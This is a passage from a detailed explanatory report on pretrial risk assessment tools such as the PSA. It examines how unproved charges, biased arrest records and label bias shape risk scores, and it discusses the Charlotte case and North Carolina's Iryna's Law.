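| One-level increase because of a charge or flag | 23.7% | 9.1% | 17.0% |
| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% | 10.9% |

Counting the booking charges, rather than only the charges that led to conviction, made the final recommendation stricter in 27.4% of cases, or roughly 460 assessments. It raised the average recommendation from 2.5 to 3.0 on the four-level scale. Among the PSA's own outputs, the violence flag was the most sensitive to this choice. Over half of the people with a flag would have lost it if staff had counted only the charges that led to conviction.

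Unproved charges produced a flag for 14.5% of black defendants and 8.2% of others. Most of that gap arose because black defendants were flagged more often overall. Unproved charges accounted for about 56% of black defendants' flags and 52% of others'. They made the final recommendation stricter about equally often, in 27.2% of black defendants' cases and 27.5% of others'. This was partly because more black defendants were already at or near the top level before staff considered the charges, so an additional serious charge could not raise their recommendation as much. Lum and colleagues warn that a racial gap could appear in a county with a more lenient matrix.

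### How much weight the 27% can bear

Much of the effect came from San Francisco's policy rather than the PSA's formula. The current charge does not affect the missed-court or new-arrest score, and officials wrote the automatic exclusions. In the newer version of the PSA, such rules are optional guidance. The effect would be much smaller in a county that ignored the charge when setting conditions, and would come only from how the county used the flag.

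In another respect, the study understates the influence of unproved accusations, because its second run removed unproved charges only from the current case. It kept older pending charges, including any that a court later dismissed.

Chesa Boudin, one of the paper's three authors, worked for the public defender's office, which supplied the data and represented the people in them. By the time the paper appeared, San Francisco had elected him district attorney, according to *Overbooking's Impact on Pre-Trial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020), a summary from HRDAG, the human rights research group where the other two authors worked. An office that defends people has an interest in showing that police overcharge them. That interest is more likely to have influenced the research question and the wording, such as calling any charge without a conviction "unfair", than the counts, which follow from published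 rules. The sample is a bigger limitation because it covers only the public defender's clients in one city in one year.

The hardest problem is using conviction to judge whether a charge was well founded. The researchers counted people who pleaded guilty only to charges from another case as having no conviction in this one, which exaggerates the share of unsupported charges. When they removed those cases, the numbers fell but the overall pattern remained. Guilty pleas can also cause the opposite error by making a weak charge look well founded.

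The study also does not include re-arrests or judges' decisions, so it cannot show whether the stricter recommendations were less accurate or whether anyone stayed in jail because of them. A charge that a prosecutor drops might still help predict risk. The 27% measures how much the recommendations depended on charges that did not lead to a conviction, which is a fairness problem even if those charges helped predict risk.

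### Conviction as a substitute

Counting only convictions would exclude dismissed arrests, which may be too weak to count. It would still rely mostly on cases in which no jury weighed the evidence, because more than nine in ten convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas.

Lum and colleagues cite five studies which found that detention before trial leads people to plead guilty to charges they would otherwise have escaped. At least two of the studies used the random assignment of judges. Detained people usually face stronger cases to begin with, so simply comparing their conviction rate with that of released people would not show much about the effect of detention. But if judges are assigned by chance, defendants who get strict judges should otherwise be like those who get lenient ones, and a difference in their conviction rates points to detention as the cause.

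An inflated booking charge can lead to a conviction that raises the defendant's later risk scores. For example, police may book a man on an inflated charge, which leads to a stricter recommendation, and the judge detains him. After three weeks, he pleads guilty so he can go home. The conviction will add points to his score the next time police arrest him. Prosecutors may also start plea negotiations from the booking charge, so a high initial charge can lead to a more serious conviction even without detention.

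Conviction records also reflect racial disparities. The law professor Carlos Berdejó studied plea bargaining among people with no earlier convictions who faced lower-level charges. He found that white defendants were about 74% more likely than black defendants to have misdemeanour charges that could bring imprisonment dropped or reduced. If two people do the same thing, but one has the charge dropped and the other is convicted, the PSA counts a conviction only for the second.

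A conviction is stronger evidence of guilt than an arrest, since the person has either admitted the crime or been found guilty at trial. Replacing arrests with convictions removes some error from the inputs to risk scores, but it makes the scores depend more on prosecutors' decisions and on which defendants were able to wait for a better plea offer.

### A hard case, and the one in Charlotte

A single case cannot show whether dismissed arrests predict violence. Suppose a man has been arrested twelve times, with eleven arrests dismissed and one leading to a conviction for misdemeanour trespass. He has no pending charges and has never missed court. Police arrest him for shoplifting, and the PSA gives him a new-arrest score of 2 out of 6 and no violence flag. A judge releases him, and a month later prosecutors charge him with murder. It would be very hard to tell the victim's family that the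 eleven dismissed arrests were irrelevant. But people would hear about him only because of the killing, and nobody would report on the defendants with similar records whom judges released without incident.

Many people thought something like this had happened in North Carolina. On 22 August 2025, Iryna Zarutska, a 23-year-old Ukrainian refugee, died after being stabbed on a light-rail train in Charlotte. Prosecutors charged Decarlos Brown Jr. with the killing, but no jury has heard the case. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that Brown was not mentally competent to stand trial and ordered up to four months of treatment (ABC News, *Trial over Ukrainian woman's killing on train delayed for mental health reasons*, 2026).

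Police had arrested Brown 14 times before, most recently in January 2025 for misusing the 911 emergency line, a misdemeanour. A magistrate released him on a written promise to appear. Charlotte's county, Mecklenburg, has used the PSA since 2014, according to the research organisation MDRC. *Liberal Foundations Spent Millions To Shape the 'Soft-on-Crime' Policies*, an article on the conservative news site the Washington Free Beacon, reports that the magistrate's form gave the PSA's matrix as the basis for the release. The site did not have Brown's scores but said they were "likely" high.

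Brown is not a good example of the hard case, because his record included serious convictions. A CNN report carried by KRDO lists armed robbery, felony larceny, and breaking and entering. He had also spent about five years in prison. A tool that counted only convictions would have included all of this.

The PSA's public points table allows a rough estimate of his scores. A felony conviction adds one point to the new-arrest total, a violent conviction adds one and a prison sentence adds two. Those four points convert to a score of 3 out of 6, before any points for missed hearings or pending charges. The violence flag requires four points, and his known convictions supply two. Misusing 911 is not a violent offence, so even a pending charge would not have triggered the flag. If the magistrate had too little warning, the cause was more the low weight the PSA gives old violent convictions when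 the new charge is minor than the omission of dismissed arrests.

Much of what now looks alarming about Brown lay outside his criminal history. PBS's *Charlotte officials under fire* reports that he had been briefly committed for schizophrenia before the killing. His January arrest followed repeated 911 calls from a hospital. The PSA has no factor for mental illness. A former U.S. Attorney, quoted in ABC11's *Legal experts share insight on court proceedings following deadly attack*, defended the general practice of releasing people on minor charges, arguing that jails full of misdemeanour defendants have less room for serial shooters.

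### What North Carolina changed

The legislature passed House Bill 307, known as Iryna's Law, within weeks. The governor signed it on 3 October 2025, and its main bail provisions took effect on 1 December, according to Carolina Journal's *Iryna's Law takes effect, restricts pretrial release, cashless bail* (2025).

The law moved in the opposite direction from critics of risk tools on the use of arrest records. Bromell (2026), in *Iryna's Law and Pretrial Release*, explains that magistrates and judges previously had to consider a person's record of convictions, but must now obtain a criminal history report and consider the entire history. They must therefore consider arrests that did not lead to a conviction. The report can come from the arresting officer, a pretrial services programme or the prosecutor, and the law does not specify what area it must cover, so two magistrates could see different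 records for the same person.

Other provisions depend less on arrest history. People can no longer get an unsecured bond or release into someone else's custody if, in the past ten years, they have had three or more convictions from separate court sessions, each for at least a Class 1 misdemeanour (one of the more serious grades). For people charged with a violent offence, the law presumes against release "based solely on the charging of the offense", in Bromell's words. An unproved charge therefore carries more weight here than under the PSA, where a current violent charge cannot raise the flag on its own.

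These rules might not have changed much for Brown in January 2025. The law abolished the written promise to appear, so the magistrate would have had to choose something else. But the charge was not violent, and his conviction for breaking and entering was from April 2014, just outside the ten-year window. Unless he had other qualifying convictions, the magistrate could still have released him without requiring money up front.

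The provision closest to his situation requires a mental health examination for possible commitment when a judge or magistrate has reasonable grounds to think that a defendant, on any charge, is a danger to himself or others. The legislature postponed it until 1 December 2026. Many Democrats had objected that the bill did not fund or repair the link between courts and mental health care, as Crumpler reported for North Carolina Health News.

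The law also makes release riskier for magistrates, so a cautious one now has good reason to give a page of dismissed arrests more weight than it deserves. A magistrate who releases someone charged with a violent offence, or someone with three qualifying convictions, must explain the conditions in writing, and Bromell warns that magistrates who fail to do so may face suspension or removal.

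## How well arrests measure offending

Most crimes lead to no arrest, and these missing arrests can distort comparisons between people as badly as possible wrongful arrests, the main concern in the dispute over dismissed arrests. Incomplete records would still be a fair guide to who offends more if every offender ran the same risk of arrest. But that risk varies a great deal by type of crime and by place, and for some crimes by race.

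### The chance that an offence leads to an arrest

The **arrest rate per offence** is the share of offences for which police arrest someone. It equals the chance that police learn of an offence multiplied by the chance that they then make an arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a national survey in which victims said that police heard about two in five violent crimes in 2019. In FBI records from 16 states, about half of the assaults known to police led to an arrest. Multiplying the two rates (0.4 × 0.5) gives roughly one arrest for every five assaults. For robbery and rape, police made an arrest in 24% of known cases, so the overall rate may be nearer one in ten. These figures are rough because victims report some crimes more often than others.

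Frequent offenders can have a high chance of being arrested at least once even when the risk per offence is low. If someone commits ten assaults with a 20% risk of arrest each time, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one arrest is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. But their record would show only about two arrests. People who commit crimes very often also seem to have a lower risk of arrest per crime, according to research that Fogliato and colleagues cite, so arrest counts understate their offending the most.

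Comparing groups by their arrests is misleading when one group's offenses are more likely to lead to arrest. In the earlier example of dismissed arrests, police re-arrested 10% of one group and 18% of the other, although the two groups offended equally often.

### Where the estimates come from

Arrests are easy to count. The hard part is the number of offences, which researchers estimate from three kinds of data.

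| Source | How it counts offences | Where it works best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim surveys | Interviewers ask a sample of households about crimes against them and who did it | Assault, robbery, rape | Murder, drug crime, drink-driving, victims in jail or without a home |
| Self-reports | People describe their own offences and arrests | Drug use, drink-driving, youth delinquency | Offences people conceal, and people whom the survey does not reach |
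| Police incident records | Officers log offences they know about, with or without an arrest | Violence by a suspect whom someone can describe | Everything that nobody reported or saw |

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) uses two surveys to estimate how often offences lead to arrest. For drug offences and drink-driving, it calculates what share of people who admitted the offence in a national health survey had been arrested. For violence and property crime, it uses victims' accounts of whether an arrest followed. Dividing the number of arrests by the arrest rate gives an estimate of total crime, so 60 arrests at a 20% rate imply 300 offences. The paper found that black and Hispanic men who committed drug and drink-driving offences were more likely than white men to be arrested. For violence, the victim survey had too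 few Hispanic offenders to give a reliable arrest rate for them.

Self-reports can also show whether people with similar conduct acquire different records. Houlihan (2024), in *Perpetuating Disadvantage*, used a national survey that began following young people in 1997 to compare arrests, convictions and jail terms among those who reported similar delinquency. The results were mixed, with gaps by race appearing more consistently than gaps by ethnicity. Measures of individual risk and social class accounted for much of both, but this does not establish that arrest records are accurate. If police arrest poor people more readily for the same conduct, and black people are more likely to be poor, adjusting for poverty will shrink the racial gap but leave the records just as distorted.

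### Crimes that police go looking for

Victims or bystanders often call the police after a serious assault, but people who buy or sell drugs rarely report their own deals. Police find out about these deals mainly by watching, searching or posing as buyers, so the number of drug arrests in a neighbourhood depends heavily on how many officers look there. The same is true of many traffic offences.

Seattle is the best-documented example. In *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle*, Beckett (2008) examined 282 arrests for delivering drugs such as heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine, taken from four months of police reports in 2005 and 2006. She used a survey of needle-exchange clients about their suppliers and observations of two outdoor drug markets to estimate who was actually delivering drugs.

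| Group | White | Black | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers described by needle-exchange clients | 52.7% | 14.3% | 24.7% |
| Suppliers seen in two outdoor markets | 56.8% | 28.2% | 12.0% |
| People arrested for delivery | 22.3% | 67.0% | 5.7% |

Dividing each group's share of arrests by its share of suppliers gives a relative arrest rate. Police were about six times as likely to arrest a black supplier as a white one based on the market observations, and about eleven times as likely based on the needle-exchange figures. Beckett's own estimate for downtown alone is 13.6 times. The gap is large on all of these measures, but its size depends on how one counts the suppliers.

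Beckett attributes most of the racial disparity to a focus on crack cocaine. Crack alone accounted for 209 of the 282 arrests, and about three-quarters of the people arrested for it were black. Police made only 24 arrests involving just heroin, powder cocaine, methamphetamine or ecstasy. In an earlier article, *Race, Drugs, and Policing* (2006), Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst also blamed the priority police gave to outdoor sales and racially mixed areas.

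The American Civil Liberties Union and a public defender organisation commissioned the 2008 report for a lawsuit over selective enforcement, and other researchers have disputed its findings. In *Race, Place, and Drug Enforcement*, Engel, Smith and Cullen (2012) compared arrests in Seattle with residents' calls about drugs and with reported crime. According to a summary from the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, they found nearly identical arrest rates for black and white people downtown, and a lower rate for black people across the city.

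The two sides measure arrests against different benchmarks. Calls to the police probably reflect dealing that bothers the neighbours, mostly street dealing. They are a reasonable way to judge whether police went where residents wanted them, although Beckett found that most of the arrests did not involve a civilian complaint. But they measure offending poorly, since a sale in a private flat is the same crime and prompts no call. Beckett's comparison, despite its small samples, is closer to the right one for judging what a drug arrest reveals about a person's conduct.

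Differences between cities also suggest that arrests are an imperfect measure of offending. Among the 39 mid-sized cities Beckett lists for 2006, Black residents' drug arrest rate was 1.4 times that of white residents in Anaheim, California, and 20 times in Minneapolis. Drug use and dealing surely vary between cities, but probably not by that much. Arrests like these count towards the PSA's new-arrest outcome.

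### The case for violent arrests

Many researchers accept that drug arrests are a poor measure of offending and rely on arrests for violence instead. Fogliato and colleagues quote Jennifer Skeem and PSA co-developer Christopher Lowenkamp, who called such arrests "the most unbiased criterion [of offense] available". This view rests on three claims: the racial mix of offenders described by victims matches that of the people police arrest, police are no more likely to make an arrest for a reported violent offence when the suspect is black, and officers have less discretion when someone is hurt.

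*Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021), a report for the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics, compares victims' descriptions of offenders with national arrest figures for rape, robbery and assault. The victim data come from the National Crime Victimization Survey, which covered 151,055 households in 2018.

| Group | Share of population | Offenders, all incidents | Offenders, incidents reported to police | People arrested |
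|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60.4% | 52.2% | 48.3% | 45.9% |
| Black | 12.5% | 28.9% | 34.9% | 33.0% |
| Hispanic | 18.3% | 14.2% | 12.6% | 17.6% |

Among violent crimes that police heard about, black and white people's shares of arrests are very close to their shares of reported offenders. Dividing the first share by the second gives 0.95 for both groups. The equal ratios are evidence against the claim that police arrest black people for violence far out of proportion to the crimes that victims report.

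Arrests match offending less closely once unreported crimes are included. The same ratio becomes 1.14 for black offenders and 0.88 for white offenders, so arrests somewhat overstate the black share of violent offending. The difference arises before police make any decision, because victims reported a larger share of the crimes in which they described a black offender. Part of the reason may be that people are more likely to report serious crimes, and black offenders made up about half of the robbers in the survey but under a quarter of those who committed simple assault. Only the difference for white offenders is larger than sampling error would explain, so the evidence for this pattern is only suggestive.

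The comparison is much less reassuring for Hispanic people, who made up 17.6% of arrests but 12.6% of the offenders victims reported. Some of that gap may be survey error, because victims could not say whether the offender was Hispanic in 9% of incidents with a single offender and 12% of those with several.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that reliable data exist only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes, and that no evidence supports the presumption that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. This is about right for drug dealing, where even careful estimates range widely. It is too strong for robbery and assault, because the victim usually saw the offender and, in two-thirds of violent incidents, recognised at least one offender. The survey does show a higher rate of violent offending among black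 people, though it cannot show why. The Sentencing Project, a group that favours criminal justice reform, discusses such gaps in its report *One in Five* in the context of concentrated poverty, which it traces to segregation and disinvestment.

The argument about police discretion is the weakest of the three. Officers have little discretion in murder cases, but most violent crime is simple assault, often a shove or a punch that causes no serious injury. Whether a simple assault leads to an arrest can depend on the officer and on whether local law requires an arrest in domestic cases.

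### Arrest rates in 16 states

A national match can hide large differences. Fogliato and colleagues looked for them in the National Incident-Based Reporting System, through which police agencies send the FBI details of each known offence, including those with no arrest. They used data from 2007 to 2016 for the 16 states that were submitting all their crime data through the system in 2014. They included only incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as black or white, and excluded cases that police closed without an arrest for reasons outside their control, such as the suspect's death. That left about 3.5 million incidents, 77% of them simple assaults.

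| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, black offenders | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

Arrest rates are similar for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, police arrested white offenders more often, the opposite of what you would expect from the Seattle drug figures.

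Most of the gap comes from where people live. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were black. Within each city, police arrested black and white offenders at similar rates, but pooling the two cities produces a gap of 15 percentage points. For example, if three-quarters of the black offenders were in Memphis and three-quarters of the white offenders were in Nashville, the pooled arrest rates would be 0.75 × 26 + 0.25 × 54 = 33% for black offenders and 47% for white offenders, even if police in each city arrested both groups at the same rate. Statisticians call this distortion Simpson's paradox.

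Michigan has the same pattern. Detroit police made arrests in 20% of simple assaults, compared with 43% in the rest of the state, and Detroit accounts for 36% of the Michigan incidents with black offenders but only 2% of those with white offenders. In South Carolina, however, white offenders had clearly higher arrest rates in both the core cities and the surrounding areas. Arrest rates also vary widely between states, with fewer than 35% of simple assaults leading to an arrest in Arkansas and 82% in Vermont.

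Arrest rates also vary with the victim's race. For aggravated assaults between people of different races, the arrest rate was 51% whether the offender was black or white. It was 62% across all white offenders, most of whom had white victims, and 43% when both the offender and the victim were black. So the low rate for black offenders is largely due to the low rate for crimes against black victims.

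Fogliato and colleagues then used logistic regression to adjust for the circumstances of each crime, such as weapons, injuries, location, and whether the offender and victim knew each other. The odds of arrest were still about 27% higher for white robbers than for black ones. For assault the difference shrank to 3 or 4%, and for murder and rape it was not statistically significant. Fogliato and colleagues did not trust these numbers as measures of the effect of race, and tested them by refitting the model on different mixes of cases. A sound model would have given roughly the same answer each time, but in theirs the white offender's higher chance of arrest generally appeared when the victim was white, and weakened or reversed when the victim was black.

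### Why the rates differ

Fogliato and colleagues offer two main explanations. Police may put less effort into solving the less serious crimes against black victims, a hypothesis criminologists call benign neglect. Residents who distrust the police, often after years of heavy-handed policing, may also be less willing to name a suspect or give evidence. The two can reinforce each other, since people have little reason to cooperate with a department that rarely solves crimes on their street.

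The data are insufficient to determine which matters more. Police closed cases because a victim refused to cooperate about equally often across racial groups, which seems to count against distrust as the explanation. But police can use that category only after they have identified the suspect and have enough evidence for an arrest, so it leaves out witnesses who never said anything.

Record-keeping could account for some of the variation. If an agency fails to report incidents that did not lead to an arrest, its arrest rate will look too high. The data also exclude complaints that police judged unfounded, and mostly count Hispanic people as white. The 16 states do not include California, Texas, Florida or New York, so the same gaps may not hold there. Even if these records were perfect, they would omit most violent crimes, because police never hear about them.

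Violent arrests still have some value as a measure of offending. They give little support to the idea that police arrest black people for violence more often than their reported offences warrant. But a Memphis resident can be much less likely to be arrested than a Nashville resident who commits the same assault, and a tool trained on arrests will treat the Memphis resident as safer.

### Missed offenders and wrongful arrests

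Arrest records can miss an offence, like Cole's undetected phone theft, or include one that never happened. Comparing arrests with offences can detect missed offenders, but it can overlook wrongful arrests.

Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 100 people commit one offence each, and in group B, 200 do. Police arrest half of the offenders in both groups. They also arrest 1% of the innocent people in group A (9 people) and 2% of those in group B (16 people).

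| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | 100 | 200 |
| Offenders arrested | 50 | 100 |
| Innocent people arrested | 9 | 16 |
| Arrests per 100 offences | 59 | 58 |

An innocent person in group B is twice as likely to spend a night in jail, even though police treat the groups almost identically by the usual measure. A similar disparity could exist despite the close match between victims' descriptions and arrests in 2018, because the survey shows what share of offenders were black, not whether the black people police arrested had committed the offenses.

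Data on wrongful arrests are scarce. Fogliato and colleagues could not identify wrongful arrests in the FBI records, but they cite evidence that these may be a considerable share of arrests, even for very serious crimes. Dismissals are a poor measure of wrongful arrests because prosecutors also drop cases against guilty people.

Both errors also make it risky to correct arrest data with a single adjustment for race. If an analyst assumed that police over-arrest black people for every crime and scaled down black arrest counts accordingly, the figures for drug dealing would probably become more accurate, but the robbery figures for the 16 states would become less accurate.

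In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) review the research on racial differences in arrest as a measure of crime. They point out that most tests of risk tools for racial bias in effect treat arrests as an unbiased measure of offending, though criminologists have long doubted this. They describe several ways biased arrest records could bias a tool, but find that few researchers have tried to measure the size of that bias.

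## How errors in arrest records change a risk score

Pretrial tools use a person's past criminal records as features, and developers use a new entry, the re-arrest, as the label to build and test the formula. **Feature bias** is systematic error in an input, so that people who behaved the same way in the past have different records. **Label bias** is systematic error in the recorded outcome, so that people who behave the same way after release have different labels. Uneven policing usually causes both, and the combination is harder to detect than either one alone.

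*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) illustrates feature bias with a black and a white defendant who have made the same number of drug sales and are equally risky. If police arrest black sellers more readily, the black defendant has more drug arrests, and a tool that counts them rates him higher. Developers can fix this fairly easily if the label, the recorded outcome the tool is trained to predict, is accurate. They can let the weight of a drug arrest vary by group, so that it adds fewer points for a black defendant, for whom it is weaker evidence of risk. The paper calls label bias, in which the recorded outcomes are wrong, "perhaps the most serious obstacle facing fair machine learning", because developers use those outcomes to set the weights.

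### Two people with two arrests each

Suppose Ellis and Frank each have two arrests from the past five years. Where Ellis lives, 10% of offences lead to an arrest, and where Frank lives, 25% do. The estimated number of past offences is therefore about 20 for Ellis (2 ÷ 0.10) and 8 for Frank (2 ÷ 0.25), but a tool that counts prior arrests gives them the same score.

If both carry on as before for another five years, Ellis commits 20 more offences and Frank commits 8, and each can expect two more arrests. A researcher who checks the score against re-arrests finds it calibrated, because police re-arrest people with the same score equally often in both areas. But Ellis commits two and a half times as many offences as Frank, so the score overstates Frank's offending relative to Ellis's. The check doesn't detect this because re-arrests contain the same error as the arrest records used to calculate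 the score.

Now suppose the researcher finds a label based on offences that police detect equally well in both areas, with 20% leading to arrest. Ellis can expect four new arrests and Frank 1.6. The same score now goes with very different outcomes, which reveals the error. The researcher can easily correct it by fitting the formula separately in each area, which would give two expected new arrests for each prior arrest where Ellis lives and 0.8 where Frank lives. With the original labels, the same procedure would give a weight of one in both areas and leave the error in place.

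Label bias alone leads to a different mistake. Suppose the court knew that Ellis and Frank had each committed 10 offences, and scored them equally. If both keep offending at the same rate, Ellis can expect one new arrest and Frank 2.5. Judged by arrests, the tool seems to underestimate Frank's risk, and a developer who adds points for his area to correct this makes an accurate score less accurate.

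| Error | What the tool counts | New offences (Ellis, Frank) | New arrests (Ellis, Frank) | Result of a test on re-arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature bias only | 2 arrests each | 20, 8 | 4, 1.6 | Finds the real error |
| Label bias only | 10 offences each | 10, 10 | 1, 2.5 | Finds an error that does not exist |
| Both | 2 arrests each | 20, 8 | 2, 2 | Finds nothing |

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, applied this reasoning to ProPublica's COMPAS data. Police in Broward County re-arrested black defendants at a rate about 12 percentage points higher than white defendants. The researchers calculated what would follow if the true re-offence rates were equal, so that 12 in every 100 white defendants had re-offended without being caught. In most of the scenarios, the racial gaps in the tool's errors grew. If the tool gave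 most of those uncaught offenders low scores, it missed even more white offenders than the re-arrest data suggest. The calculation assumes no wrongful arrests and no uncaught black offenders. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but they keep the algebra simple, and the paper shows how to relax the second. The results show that a modest amount of hidden offending can overturn a conclusion about fairness, and re-arrest data alone cannot show how much hidden offending there is.

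The estimates of 20 and 8 offences also rely too heavily on the arrest records. Someone with two arrests may just have been unlucky, so a better estimate lies between the number the record implies and the average for everybody. Suppose people in both areas commit an average of 10 offences every five years, with most people well below that and a few far above it (an exponential distribution). The best estimate for someone with two arrests is then 3 ÷ (0.1 + the arrest rate), which gives 15 offences for Ellis and 8.6 for Frank. Multiplying by the arrest rates gives 1.5 new arrests for Ellis and 2.1 for Frank, so Frank can expect more arrests than Ellis even though he is expected to commit fewer offences.

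### Features that predict arrest better and crime worse

A developer who saw only the arrests would conclude that the area is a useful feature, because among people with two prior arrests, those in Frank's area have more re-arrests. Adding the area therefore improves the prediction of re-arrest, but it also raises Frank's score above Ellis's, even though Ellis is more likely to commit a crime.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show when adding a feature to a model trained on re-arrests makes its predictions of crime worse. This happens if, among people who are alike on everything else in the model, those with the feature have more re-arrests but commit less crime, or the reverse. It also happens if the feature has no relation to crime. The proof measures error as the average squared gap between prediction and outcome,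 and assumes that the fuller model is linear in the added feature.

Adding a feature changes that error by V − 2C. V measures how far the feature spreads out the predictions for otherwise similar people, and it cannot be negative. C is the covariance between those predictions and crime, which is positive if the predictions move in the right direction. The error grows when C is zero or negative. It also grows when C is positive but less than half of V, so a feature that moves predictions in the right direction can still increase the error.

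Neighbourhood can meet the condition because prior arrests depend on both conduct and policing. People in heavily policed areas might offend at the same rate as everyone else. But among people with two prior arrests, those from heavily policed areas have probably committed fewer offences, because each offence was more likely to lead to an arrest. If habits persist, they will also offend less in future, though police will still arrest them more readily. The negative link between neighbourhood and crime therefore appears only when the model includes prior arrests.

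The paper shows this in a simulated population, with policing, conduct and arrests on a common scale. Policing and conduct each affect arrests with a strength of 0.4, and conduct persists over time with the same strength. The appendix to an earlier version, *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023), derives the covariances. If neighbourhood has no effect on conduct, then among people with equal arrest records its covariance with later crime is −0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or −0.064, and its covariance with later arrests is +0.31. The covariance with later crime turns positive once neighbourhood's effect on conduct reaches about 0.09. But the V − 2C formula implies that adding neighbourhood does harm until that effect reaches about 0.38, nearly as strong as the effect of policing on arrests.

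The condition also holds for the earlier hypothetical groups with and without dismissed arrests, which offended equally often but were re-arrested at different rates. Adding dismissed arrests to that model would make it predict re-arrest better but crime worse.

A common objection to fairness adjustments is that they make a tool less accurate. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the supposed loss is in accuracy at predicting re-arrest, which matters less than accuracy at predicting crime. Their causal analysis of the COMPAS data also finds racial bias in the dataset, which common prediction models then made worse. The V − 2C result shows that their reply can be correct, since leaving out a feature can reduce accuracy for re-arrest while increasing it for crime. Whether a particular adjustment does this depends on unrecorded offending.

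### The test on felony cases

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used 25,918 cases of black and non-Hispanic white people arrested for a felony in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The simpler of their two models predicted re-arrest from age and the number of past arrests. The other also included whether the arrest took place in a police district with a disproportionately high number of arrests.

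The researchers used real re-arrest records but simulated the later crimes, because no county records who offends. They gave each person a probability of offending that fell with age and rose with past arrests, then raised or lowered it in high-policing districts by an amount they could vary. For example, a 30-year-old with two past arrests has a 43% chance of offending outside those districts. Inside them, the chance might be 31% under one setting and 55% under another. For each setting, the researchers compared the models by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen offender above a randomly chosen non-offender.

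The simpler model predicted crime better whenever the high-policing districts had less crime among otherwise similar people, while the fuller model did better when those districts had sufficiently more. Whether a tool in that county should include location therefore depends on which setting matches reality, and this cannot be determined from arrest data. The settings that favour the fuller model are hard to dismiss, since a district may have many arrests because it has a lot of crime.

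Medical data can include both a proxy and a direct measure of what it stands for, and no comparable data exist for crime. Some health systems use predicted spending as a proxy for need when choosing patients for extra care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained one model to predict costs from 150 facts about each patient, and another to predict them from 128, leaving out past spending and demographics. The smaller model identified more of the patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, however many places the programme had. It also selected more black patients. The data were an artificial copy of real patient records, made to protect privacy.

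### Modelling the arrest process

Leaving a feature out also throws away information. A court that knew the arrest rates were 10% and 25% would do better to keep the area in the model and use it to correct the arrest counts. Without the area, Ellis and Frank get equal scores, which is still an error, though a smaller one than ranking Frank higher.

Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, treat crime as a hidden quantity and specify how crime and policing combine to produce arrests. In the same simulated population, their model predicted crime better than either ordinary model, and almost as well as one trained on the crimes themselves.

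That result depends on knowing the arrest process. The researchers gave their model starting values close to the true strength of two effects, neighbourhood on conduct and conduct on arrests. They knew the true values because they had simulated the population. With wrong values, the model was less accurate. A wrong value for the effect of neighbourhood on conduct also made its errors vary with neighbourhood again. Their other example is diabetes, where blood tests in a national survey can supply the missing values. About 29% of diabetics without health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. No equivalent test exists for crimes such as burglary, and the researchers accept that predictions of crime rest on "untestable assumptions". Ordinary models also depend on such assumptions, but leave them unstated. An explicit model at least lets a critic change an assumption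 and see how the scores change.

### Estimating the crimes that led to no arrest

Zilka and colleagues wanted to know how large the effect is on tools that courts already use. They took arrest records from Harris County, Texas, for 1992 to 2012, drew 10,000 people at random, and filled in the crimes that their records probably missed:

1. For each type of crime, and for each group by age, sex and race, they estimated total offences from arrests and national survey arrest rates, as described earlier.
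2. They subtracted the arrests, so 60 arrests and an estimated 300 offences leave 240 offences with no arrest. People with no record at all commit some of these, so a setting controls how many go to the people in the sample.
3. They distributed the missing offences at random within each group, giving more to people with more arrests for the same type of crime.
4. They matched black and white people of the same sex and broad age group who had similar numbers of each type of offence, and compared their risk scores.

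As a baseline, they also matched people on arrests alone. The table shows how much higher black people's scores were on average, as a percentage of each tool's range.

| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1% | 7.1% |
| PSA, violence | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| VPRAI (Virginia) | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| OGRS3 (a British tool) | 0.5% | 4.5% |

The PSA's new-arrest score runs from 1 to 6, so 7.1% of its range is about a third of a point. That change is small for most people, but it is enough to move some into a stricter cell of a county's matrix. The baseline column resembles the usual evidence in a tool's favour. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) observes that many re-arrest tools pass as objective because people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same prediction.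 The predictions for Ellis and Frank would also meet that standard.

The direction of the result mostly follows from the method. If black people are more likely to be arrested for the same offence, then a black and a white person with equal offences will tend to have unequal records, and tools that count records will score them differently. The study adds an estimate of the size of that difference. Because it compares scores with past offences, it measures feature bias but not label bias.

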